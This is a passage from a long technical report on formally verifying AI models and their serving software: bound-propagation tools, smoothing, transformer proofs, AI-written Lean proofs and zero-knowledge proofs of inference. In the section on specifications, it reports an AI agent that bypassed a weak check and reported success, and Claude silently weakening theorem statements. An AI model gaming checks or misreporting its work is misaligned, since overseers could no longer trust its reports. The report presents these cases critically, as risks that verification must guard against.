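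The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on how many units are undecided than on the number of parameters, and the number of undecided units depends on how much the input may change. The VGG16 problems range from changing one pixel of a photograph to changing all 150,528 of its colour values. A small enough change leaves most units on one side of zero, so a tool may need few splits even in a large network. A proof that covers a wide variety of inputs would leave many more units undecided.

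The sets for vision transformers and for photo classifiers with 100 and 200 categories deliberately exclude problems that a simple bound could solve, so their failure rates overstate how often the tools would fail on randomly chosen pictures. The short time limits also make the competition partly a test of speed, but longer limits don't always help much. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 1,000 seconds for each, and 2,994 still ran out of time.

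Training for verifiability also lowers accuracy. One of Kaulen's classifiers labelled 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, and the tool could prove that 66 per cent would keep their correct label if every colour value changed by up to 2 shades out of 255. For changes of up to 8 shades, the figures for a similar network were only 57 and 35 per cent. Ordinary training can reach well over 90 per cent accuracy on the same pictures, but without any guarantee.

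A few of the competition's results should be treated with caution. The tool ACT proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than the winner. But the set contained hardly any false properties, so it could not expose a tool that wrongly accepts them, and the organisers penalised 10 of ACT's answers elsewhere. In a set about cruise control for cars, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of 50 properties while two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property must have been both proved and refuted. The rules don't penalise a counterexample that only just misses the boundary because of rounding, which probably explains the contradiction.

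Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the regular problems and had no penalties. AI can evidently write a good verification tool, but Vibecheck still works by computing bounds and splitting problems into cases.

### More memory and smaller pieces

A tool that runs on one graphics processor can verify only what fits in that processor's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods used to train large models to spread the work over two processors.

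Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculation among processors. On a network with a single very large hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But exact bounds for the units inside the divided layers would have required constant communication between the processors, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the interval method there. This made the bounds much less accurate in deeper networks. For the shallowest of three handwritten-digit classifiers, the bounds matched those from one processor almost perfectly, but for a deeper one they were off by up to 5.6, and for the deepest by up to 792. The bounds remained sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

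Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage. Each processor keeps half the weights, fetches the other half of each layer just before using it, and discards that half afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those computed without sharding. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent.

Dividing the weights between processors saved almost no memory once branch and bound began, because the tool then has to store adjustable slopes for every unit in every case it is working on. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes too. They proved a property of a photo classifier with 95 megabytes of weights and ran the method on a small vision transformer. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on more than two processors.

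Another approach is to verify the network in parts. Suppose the first half computes f1 and the second half f2. The tool finds a set A and proves two statements:

- f1(x) is in A for every x in X.
- f2(a) has the property ψ for every a in A.

Together the two statements prove the property for the whole network, and the tool never has to hold both halves in memory at once. The hard part is choosing A. If A is too large, the second statement may be false even though the network satisfies the property, and if A is too small, the first is false. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rough A and refines it repeatedly. On 140 properties of 7 networks, this method proved nearly seven times as many as the best existing tools. However, splitting a network reduces memory use more than it reduces the number of cases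 to check, and each cut discards some information about how the two halves depend on each other.

Splitting a proof into parts also makes it easier to reuse work after an update. If the developer changes only the second half of the model, the statement proved about the first half still holds. But retraining usually changes weights throughout a model, and every bound depends on the weights. The tool could reuse its old list of cases, which avoids another search for good splits, but it would have to compute new bounds for each case. Retraining may also have made some properties false.

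A developer could instead prove the property in advance for every set of weights within a small distance of the current ones. An update within that distance would then need no new proof. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, now handles such changes to weights. But allowing the weights to vary makes the bounds looser, and the distance has to be small for the proof to succeed.

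### Certificates from random samples

A developer who accepts a small chance of error can verify much larger networks. One method, randomized smoothing, starts by turning the network into a different classifier. To label a picture, it makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and picks the most common answer. If the true probability of that answer is at least p, and p is more than a half, no change to the picture smaller than

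R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is the length of the change, treating the picture as a list of numbers from 0 to 1.

If σ is 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.62. That radius would allow one colour value to change by about 62 per cent of its range, or every value in a VGG16 picture to change by less than half a shade.

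The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or structure, and the developer doesn't have to analyse individual units. Certifying a picture does take 1,000 runs of the network. The certificate applies to the voting classifier, so the developer has to deploy that classifier, which needs many runs whenever somebody uses it. The certificate for a given picture also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, which running more copies can reduce but not eliminate.

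NNV and its successor n2v use another statistical method, conformal prediction. They draw random inputs from X and measure how far the network's outputs differ from the predicted outputs. After 999 inputs, a further random input has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a larger difference than any seen so far. This also works for networks too large for exact bounds. However, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, because it applies only to a further input drawn at random.

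SobolBox, a tool in the competition, treats the network as a black box. It samples inputs, then searches around the most extreme results, and if it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. Its developer calls these reports high-confidence but unsound. On the image generators, it got credit for 19 of 21 answers and a penalty for the other two.

For a chatbot, random sampling has the same limits as the test of 500 secret requests. Smoothing is hard to apply to text because a word can't be changed slightly. A developer can delete or replace words at random and take a vote among the model's answers, but the resulting guarantee covers only a few changed words, not a rephrasing of the whole request.

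### Why text is harder than pictures

A proof about a language model has to cover a number of texts that grows exponentially with their length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool that can only send prompts and read replies would, in the worst case, have to try every permitted text. To do better, a tool has to use the model's weights and handle many texts together.

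The question is decidable for a finite context window and finite-precision arithmetic, because a computer could in principle try every input. Without those limits, it may be undecidable. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return a verdict, in the idealised form that theorists often use. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network accepts at least one text. With fixed-precision arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but they found cases in which it is NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, whether or not P = NP. Like Katz and colleagues' result, these results concern the worst case, and a particular model might be much easier to verify.

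Bound propagation can cover many texts at once because a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has about 4 × 10^15 versions. A tool can draw a box around the numbers for each word and its substitutes, then compute bounds for all the versions together. But the boxes are large because even close synonyms can have quite different numbers. They also contain many points that correspond to no word, and the tool has to prove the property for those points too.

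The sentence classifiers in the competition take this approach further. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units assigns it to one of two classes. One classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The property to verify is that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the right class. The winning tool settled each of the 1,080 problems within 20 seconds and found the property false in 61 per cent of them.

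Such a classifier could screen requests before they reach a large model, which is close to what the regulator wants. But the proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the 30 numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the verified box.

Verifying the transformer itself is much harder. In an ordinary layer, one factor of every multiplication is a known weight. In attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, the network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If a number can be anything from −1 to 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but an interval calculation that treats the two factors as independent gives −1 to 1. Attention also uses softmax, which turns scores into proportions through exponentials and a division. The tool must bound each of these operations separately, and the errors accumulate over the layers.

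The vision transformers in the competition are simplified to make verification manageable. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual. They label only about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly. The 123 properties that α,β-CROWN proved each guarantee that a given picture keeps its label if every colour value changes by at most one shade.

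*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the enclosures for transformers adjustable, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. The method verified many robustness properties that earlier methods could not, though these properties still concern small changes to one input. The method's advantage grew with the number of layers, which is useful because looseness accumulates with depth.

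Another approach is to fix the prompt and check the possible replies. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, an established method for exploring every path a system can take. PCTL is a logic for statements such as "the chance of reaching a forbidden state within ten steps is below 1 per cent". The search must be bounded because the number of paths grows so fast. Following only the five most likely tokens at each of ten steps already gives about 9.8 million replies. Such a proof can apply to a model of any size, since it only requires running the model, but it does not cover other prompts or the replies that the bound excludes.

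### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

If researchers understood how a transformer solves a task, they could prove that its method works without checking every input. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 very small transformers that they trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The obvious proof is to run the model on every possible input. With four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 17 million inputs, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64.

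Gross and colleagues worked out what each part of the model does and calculated how much it could contribute to a mistake. They wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, which gave lower bounds on the model's accuracy. Shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the model and to give weaker bounds, while more faithful explanations gave tighter ones. The main obstacle was error with no visible structure, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in each unexplained part, and these worst cases add up.

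The proof covers the complete model and every input for its task, which few other results on transformers can match. But the task is tiny, and the proof guarantees only average accuracy across inputs. A guarantee of 95 per cent accuracy would be reassuring for a calculator that nobody attacks, but the regulator could not conclude from it that a model refuses every request it should refuse.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. The goal was to verify a circuit (a small part of the model that carries out a particular task) that decides whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

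Somani first looked for a circuit in the trained model by deleting connections and keeping those that mattered. A circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For a similar task with brackets, two successive circuits scored 247 and 255 out of 256. A third got all 512 of its test prompts right, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads. The small circuits were nearly right, but a proof requires a circuit to be right on every prompt.

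Somani therefore rebuilt the model so that a proof would be possible:

1. Simpler functions replaced softmax and the smooth activation function, and further training made it possible to remove the normalisation steps. The model predicted text slightly less well than an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same way.
2. A short program replaced the mechanism by which selected attention heads choose the tokens they read.
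3. Further training adjusted only the weights that carry information through the programmed heads. Somani froze all the others, so the training could not create a new route around the program.

The final circuit has three connections, which lead from the input through one early layer and one programmed head to the scores for the two quotation marks. Somani proved four statements about it for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts: the circuit always picks the right mark, changes to irrelevant content don't affect the choice, each connection is necessary for some prompts, and the choice stays the same under small changes to the last numbers inside the circuit.

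Only the fourth statement covers infinitely many possibilities. If m is the lead of the right mark's score over the other, and u and v are the weights that produce the two scores, the choice is safe for every change of up to ε in each number when

m > ε × Σ|u_i − v_i|

This held for every prompt with ε = 0.01, and the smallest safe change was 0.015. The whole check took 67 seconds. An earlier version took about eight minutes just to set up the equations for one prompt.

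The proofs apply only to the circuit in the rebuilt model, not to the original model or to everything the rebuilt one does. When Somani disabled both heads originally chosen for the task, the full model still picked the right mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to reach the answer. A proof about the circuit can't show what the model will do when that other route gives a different answer. The proof also compares only two scores, so it doesn't show that the model would write a quotation mark at all. The solver also found a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

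Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its choices. The method is more useful for finding which changes to a model make proofs feasible. Removing normalisation and replacing learned attention with a program both helped considerably. Doing the same for refusals would require a program that recognises a request for help with an attack, which again raises the problem of defining such a request.

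### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states. Each token moves the automaton between states and multiplies the running result by a weight. The value it assigns to the text is the total over all paths. Algorithms already exist for comparing two such automata and for checking many of their properties.

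The translation has two stages. Agarwal and colleagues first show that a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals can compute the output of an attention layer. The totals depend on the last token in the text, which the network hasn't read yet, so a complete version would need a separate set of totals for every possible last token. They then build a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the combined text. If the table has a simple enough structure, a standard method from linear algebra extracts a small automaton from it. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation, with an error that depends on how much structure the method discards.

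The theorem covers a transformer with a single attention layer and none of the other layers real models have. The table is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10 billion texts of up to two tokens, so a table for beginnings and endings of that length has about 10^20 entries. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real model.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a test for a model whose weights are secret. It samples the model's outputs and decides, with a stated confidence, whether their distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The regulator could then study the automaton instead. But the number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the length of the texts, and a model that is close to the automaton on average could still give a rare harmful reply. Agarwal and colleagues think any such method will face a similar trade-off between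 capturing what transformers can do and finishing in a reasonable time. They have not proved this, and they suggest that the regular patterns in trained models' attention might offer a way to avoid the trade-off.

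## Whether AI-written proofs remove the limit on size

A verification tool for neural networks has to find its own proof, and the search soon becomes too large as the network grows. A proof assistant such as Lean leaves the search to the user and only checks the result, so it can handle any argument that someone can write down. Until recently people had to write every step themselves, which was more work than most projects could take on. In 2026 AI agents wrote proofs of several million lines within weeks, so it might seem that they could write one about a 400-billion-parameter model.

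### A small proof in Lean

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a short function from Plonky3, a toolkit for building hash-based proof systems. Such a system shrinks a large polynomial in rounds, and the function decides how far the next round should go. Leaving out one optional input, it takes the current size h, the final size t and a cap m, and returns the smaller of h − t and m. Verifying it takes four steps:

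1. A translation program converts the original code, written in the language Rust, into a function in Lean.
2. An engineer states a theorem: whenever the function returns a result r, r ≤ m.
3. Somebody writes the proof. If h − t is less than m, the function returns h − t. Otherwise it returns m. In both cases r ≤ m.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step.

A second theorem, r ≤ h − t, looks just as obvious. But the function uses integers that can't be negative, so the subtraction goes wrong if t is larger than h. The theorem therefore assumes that h is larger than t, and the proof has to use that assumption at the right moment. Most people would skip this step in a proof on paper. The Lean proof of the second theorem takes more than 30 lines, for a function that takes about 15 lines of Rust.

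The engineers had left both theorems unproved. In February 2026 an AI system called Aleph supplied the two proofs on successive days.

### What seL4 and CompCert took

Larger programs need far more proof per line. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives figures from the original papers on two well-known projects. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that they meet their specification takes about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of C. Libraries and supporting material bring the total to about 200,000. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has 42,000 lines written in the proof assistant Coq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler itself, 4,000 define the programming languages and 32,000 are the proof.

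People spent many person-years writing these proofs. The original paper on seL4 puts the effort for its proof at about 20, somewhat below the 27 that Ammann cites. After finishing the proof, the seL4 team added one feature to the kernel and needed about another person-year to verify it again. In 1979, the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted that verification would fail because real programs keep changing.

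A study of the seL4 proofs and other large proof developments suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement. A statement twice as long would then need a proof four times as long.

### The proofs of 2026

AI has greatly reduced this labour. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) records that coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert from Coq to Lean in six weeks. According to a presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, AI helped verify a safety check for the programming language Move in 27 working days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months.

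The best cost figures come from *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), in which agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, for a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, verifying a program as long as seL4 would cost about $26,000. This is only a rough estimate, because an operating system differs from cryptographic software, but even ten times that sum would be far less than the wages for 20 person-years.

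The largest proofs are in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading an effort since 2024 to put it into Lean, which people expected to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished the task in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and used about six billion tokens. The only mathematical input from humans was occasional instructions about what to do next.

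The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded with a platform that kept a map of all the statements and showed which still needed proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to succeed by splitting large proofs into parts.

Wiles's argument already existed, but on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that he published about 17 million lines of Lean because a printed version would be too long for anyone to check. By the next day, the Lean FRO had run the code through its checker and declared full confidence in the proof. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur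 in every version.

### What DeepMind proved about Signal

The most relevant of these proofs for AI safety is about software. Google DeepMind verified parts of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and an AI agent wrote the specifications together, and other agents then worked on the proofs alone. The proofs cover the handshake that sets up a shared secret and the mechanism that keeps changing the keys during a conversation. They show, among other things, that a stolen key does not expose earlier messages and that a conversation becomes secure again after a temporary break-in.

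The agents reasoned about the machine code that an Arm processor runs. This avoids the risk that a compiler introduces a fault after verification, but it requires trusting a formal description of what the processor's instructions do. That description and the specifications come to about 26,000 lines, compared with roughly 6.5 million lines of proof. Tom's Hardware reports that 1.2 million of the proof lines concern the protocol's design and 5.3 million connect the design to the machine code.

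The work took four weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1 per cent of the code for a second look by a person. The team also put two long-repaired bugs back into a copy of the program, and both times the system proved the faulty version insecure.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small test program for two-person conversations, not all of libsignal. The proof also leaves out the rest of the app, so it would not detect code that copied messages before encryption. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proof assumes the basic cryptographic components work. Authentication in the handshake still relies on an assumption that predates post-quantum cryptography, and the warnings of December 2026 cast doubt on some assumptions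 of that kind.

DeepMind also had a head start, because the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the company has not disclosed what the project cost. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, as saying in Wired that there is a long way to go before the method scales to all software. Even so, Signal's encryption is a real product with very many users, and nobody had previously connected the security of such a protocol to its unmodified code.

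### Four problems of scale

Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years, then gave most of them up for random testing, which he found far more useful on large programs. He attributes the difficulty of using formal methods on such programs to four problems of scale, and thinks AI helps much more with some than with others.

| Problem | What kept formal methods small | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
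| Proofs | People had to write very long and detailed arguments | AI writes them, and the proof assistant rejects mistakes |
| Algorithms | Automatic tools face exponentially many cases | Little; AI can tend temperamental tools and speed up research |
| Tools | Research tools can't cope with the awkward features of real programming languages | AI makes it cheap to build the missing parts, at least as prototypes |
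| Teams | Few people have the skills, and small changes to code upset large proofs | Beginners can do useful work, and AI can repair proofs after a change |

He speaks partly from experience, having used AI to complete a sizeable proof with no previous knowledge of Lean. He expects such help to produce many people who know enough to be effective but fewer with deep expertise, because people often learn by being stuck. The benefits also go only to those with access to the best models and the money to run them.

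The problem with algorithms is the one that limits verification tools for neural networks. Donaldson doubts that AI will change it fundamentally, because a language model can't reduce the number of states a system has. But AI can make automatic tools less frustrating to use. Some tools fail on a program they previously verified because somebody renamed a variable, and an agent can try different settings until the proof succeeds again.

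Finding a proof in Lean can also be intractable in theory, yet AI does it well. Donaldson suspects that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard puzzle by search. If he is right, AI should do best on proofs that have a design to follow.

### Trained weights have no blueprint

In the Fermat, CompCert and Signal projects, people had already designed the structure that the proof relies on. Anthropic's agents could follow a simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they didn't have to discover why Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The agents that moved CompCert worked from the original proof. Signal's designers chose each step of the protocol for a reason that a cryptographer can explain.

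Nobody designed the weights of a language model in that way, and training leaves no record of why any weight has the value it does. If a model refuses every request in some class, the cause may be a simple mechanism or billions of small effects that add up to a refusal. The evidence from small models isn't encouraging. Even in the tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the main obstacle to short proofs was error with no visible structure.

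The Riemann proof is the best reason to expect more, since AI found an argument that nobody had given it. But the Riemann hypothesis concerns a single function with a short definition, while a complete statement about the regulator's model has to include 400 billion weights. A proof with just one line per weight would be about 30,000 times as long as the one for Fermat's Last Theorem.

A developer wouldn't have to write out such a proof. It could prove once that a program for bound propagation is correct, then run that program on the weights. AI is well suited to writing the correctness proof, which would spare the regulator from having to trust the tool. Running the program would be as difficult as before, because proving it correct doesn't tighten its bounds or reduce the number of cases it has to check, and human labour was never the main limit here. Vibecheck, the tool that Claude Code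 helped to build, has the same difficulties.

Most computer scientists expect that some true claims about ReLU networks have no short proof. If they are right, no author could write one, however intelligent. A claim about refusals may also be impossible to prove because it is false. If a model complies with one strangely worded request in a billion, there can be no valid proof that it refuses every request.

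AI could still help by supplying the missing structure. Agents might explain a model's workings in far more detail than people have managed, or rebuild the model with a structure that a proof can use, as Somani did with a small part of a GPT-2-sized model. Both approaches are plausible, but nobody appears to have carried out either one on a large model.

### The software that runs the model

The code around a model is ordinary software that people or coding agents wrote according to a plan, so the results of 2026 apply to it much more directly. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, are working on Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build a verified version of the software that serves language models to customers.

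This software takes many shortcuts to save time and memory. It reuses work when two prompts begin with the same text, scatters intermediate results across whatever memory is free, and adds new requests to a group that is already running. A mistake could mix up customers' data or let an attacker bring the service down. The specification, on the other hand, is unusually clear. If f(w, x) is the mathematical definition of what a model with weights w computes for a text x, and S is the fast program, the goal is to show that

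∀w, ∀x, S(w, x) = f(w, x)

Such a proof would hold for any weights that fit the architecture, so the developer could retrain the model without repeating the proof and could keep the weights secret from the people who check the proof. It would show that the program runs the model faithfully, whatever the model does. It would not show the regulator anything about refusals, but it would rule out one way in which an approved model could behave differently in use.

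Keystone has only just begun, and the definition of f will need care because rounding depends on the order of operations. A proof about source code also can't exclude faults in graphics processors and their drivers. Donaldson's earlier testing project found faults in every combination of the two that it tried, many of them in the compilers that translate programs for the chip. DeepMind avoided the compiler by reasoning about machine code, but this relied on an exact description of an Arm processor, and somebody would have to write an equally exact one for the chips that run large models.

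### Proofs about proof systems

The programs that produce and check zero-knowledge proofs are another good target, since one bug can invalidate every proof they handle. Trail of Bits exploited bugs of this kind in Google's proving program. Anthropic wrote the checker for FlashProve in Lean so it could be verified in the same language.

Klaus and colleagues applied their method to eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, a system that proves that a program ran correctly. AI dealt well with routine steps, such as following each branch of a program or doing simple arithmetic with inequalities. People still had to find the facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, connect the code to abstract algebra, and decide what to prove. The sample is small, because Aleph completed only the two theorems about rounds. DeepMind's agents wrote millions of lines later the same year, so fewer proofs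 probably need a person now.

A correct program can still implement a faulty design. Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, designed VEIL to add secrecy to hash-based proofs, many of which don't hide the secret data by themselves. VEIL adds about 3 per cent overhead to proving. Its security depended on 30 pages of new mathematics that no outsider had reviewed, so the company had Claude formalise the main theorems in Lean. Dalal describes the result in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*.

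Lean exposed an error in Succinct's claim that one of its protocols was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that somebody without the secret could fabricate records that follow exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The probabilities differ very slightly, so the protocol is only statistically zero-knowledge. The claim also assumed a checker that follows the rules. Dalal says the difference doesn't matter in practice, because real systems replace the checker's questions with hashes. The error was small, but experts had missed it in their own protocol.

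The exercise took one to two times as many human hours as writing the paper, whereas experts often need ten times as many. Dalal doesn't regard it as a substitute for peer review. It also covers only the mathematics, not the program, so it could still miss a fault like the ones in Google's code.

### Who checks the specification

Lean can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem expresses what its author meant. People have to check the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish what it is meant to. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the trusted base is tiny. The statement fits on one line, and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Lean's main mathematical library. For Signal, the trusted base is 26,000 lines, and DeepMind's team spent most of its effort on specifications.

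Succinct had the same experience. Claude's definitions were cluttered, and Dalal's team revised them dozens of times until people could read them. Claude also couldn't define an interactive protocol, so the team did that by hand. Some errors were easy to overlook. Claude sometimes changed "for every A there is a B" into "there is a single B that works for every A", which is like changing "every lock has a key" into "one key opens every lock". It also gave the hypothetical attacker less information than a real one would have, so a soundness theorem would have covered only weaker attacks. Dalal recommends that people write the trusted base themselves and leave only the proofs to AI.

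Other projects have let such errors through. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and proved it correct. One program for encoding post-quantum data passed even though it worked for only one of the possible settings, and another passed even though it derived keys with their parts in the wrong order. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. Dalal never caught Claude doing this, but only a check that an agent can't bypass protects against it without relying on the agent's honesty.

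A specification can also be correct but cover less than a reader expects. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), AI agents verified a program for post-quantum digital signatures. The theorem assumes that signing succeeds before an internal counter runs out. It doesn't show that signing ever finishes, or that the signatures are secure. Even in the small example from Plonky3, the second theorem as printed covers only rounds without the optional input. The result also holds for rounds with that input, but Lean would still have accepted the narrower theorem if it didn't.

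Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Chaudhuri, in comments to Wired, opposed letting AI write both the specifications and the proofs, comparing it to sitting an exam one has set oneself. As a compromise, his team had AI help draft the specifications and experts approve each one.

Reviewers have some ways to make this work easier. Succinct found most of the problems only after it built a document that sets each theorem in English beside its Lean version. Donaldson suggests testing specifications with random examples, as engineers test programs. DeepMind's reintroduced bugs also helped test the specification, because one that accepted the faulty versions would have been too weak. This works when engineers know what a failure looks like. The regulator could try it with replies that everyone agrees are harmful, but a person would still have to decide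 the disputed cases.

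## What zero-knowledge proofs cost for frontier models

Proving which model wrote a reply takes far more computation than writing it. The usual measure is prover overhead, the computation needed to produce a proof divided by the computation being proved. For a 400-billion-parameter model, the overhead is now roughly 70 to 95. That is too much to prove every reply to the public, but a developer could prove a small random sample. Nobody has yet proved a full training run of a large model.

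### From ten years to a few seconds

A few years ago, zero-knowledge proofs could be impractical even for a modest network. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) gives a proving time of ten years for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with the pairing-based system Groth16. The keys for producing and checking the proof would take up more than 1,000 terabytes.

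Systems designed for neural networks did much better. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter language model had processed 2,048 tokens. zkGPT, from 2025, proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in 22 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor. Lagrange Labs lists GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 among the models its DeepProve system can prove from end to end.

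Some published estimates overstate how long these proofs take. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a check that needs less computation, estimated that a proof of a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to produce and 18 days to check. Those figures match 2,000 times the 986 seconds that zkLLM needs to commit to its largest model and 2,000 times the 803 seconds it needs to produce a proof. If they were calculated that way, they are far too high, because a developer commits to a model only once and one proof can cover all the tokens. Although the model generates tokens one at a time, a single pass over the finished reply can recompute the scores for every position.

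The table shows the main systems for large models. The zkLLM figures are those reported in *Sable*, and the VerInf figures are Anthropic's, as reported by Infobae.

| System | Model and parameters | Processor | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | A100 | 2,048 | 803 seconds | | |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | | |
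| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | Up to 16,000 at a time | 1 second per 53–77 tokens | | |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | 18.8 MB per request | 17 seconds per request |

These rows describe different achievements. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so its proofs take less work than its size suggests. Sable's proofs don't hide the weights, and it ran on a graphics processor with 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's. Attestable, a startup that raised $20 million, has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the company labels its results as alpha, and nobody outside the company can rerun them. Song reports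 a 30-kilobyte proof in 2.04 seconds for FlashProve-Next, but apparently for one component rather than a whole reply.

Dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters each token uses makes the systems easier to compare. zkLLM took 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on the model in the table. Attestable's figures imply 0.4 to 0.6 if its model uses all its parameters for every token. Several teams with different designs have therefore reached about the same proving time, roughly a fiftieth of zkLLM's. VerInf's figures imply about 3,200 picoseconds, though on unstated hardware.

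Much of the saving comes from using smaller numbers. zkLLM's elliptic curve requires numbers of about 255 bits. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers and Sable 31-bit ones, which processors multiply far more quickly. But sums can exceed a smaller prime p. Sable's p is 2,130,706,433, so a sum that is wrong by exactly that amount looks correct. The developer therefore also has to prove that no sum can wrap around.

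Table lookups, which the developer proves by comparing two sums of fractions, have a similar weakness. If the developer used a false entry v p times, its fractions would add up to p/(α − v), which is zero modulo p, so the comparison would not reveal the entry. A proof of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5 involves about 720 billion lookups, far more than p. Sable splits them into groups of at most 2^30, about half of p, so no entry can occur p times in a group.

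FlashProve and Sable also replace elliptic curves with hash functions, so the December 2026 warnings about curves don't affect them directly. zkLLM uses BLS12-381, one of the curves now in doubt. Hash-based proofs are larger, however. An auditor can download 141 megabytes for one reply, but a customer on a phone would not want to. The plan in *Sable* is to prove that the checker would accept the large proof, and to send only this second, much smaller proof. The paper estimates that this would add about 10 per cent to the proving work, but some of the necessary parts don't exist yet.

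Most of the computation in a zero-knowledge proof seems to go into proving the arithmetic, not hiding the weights. FlashProve hides the weights and needs about as much computation per parameter and token as Sable, which does not hide them. The small overhead of Succinct's VEIL also supports this conclusion.

### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

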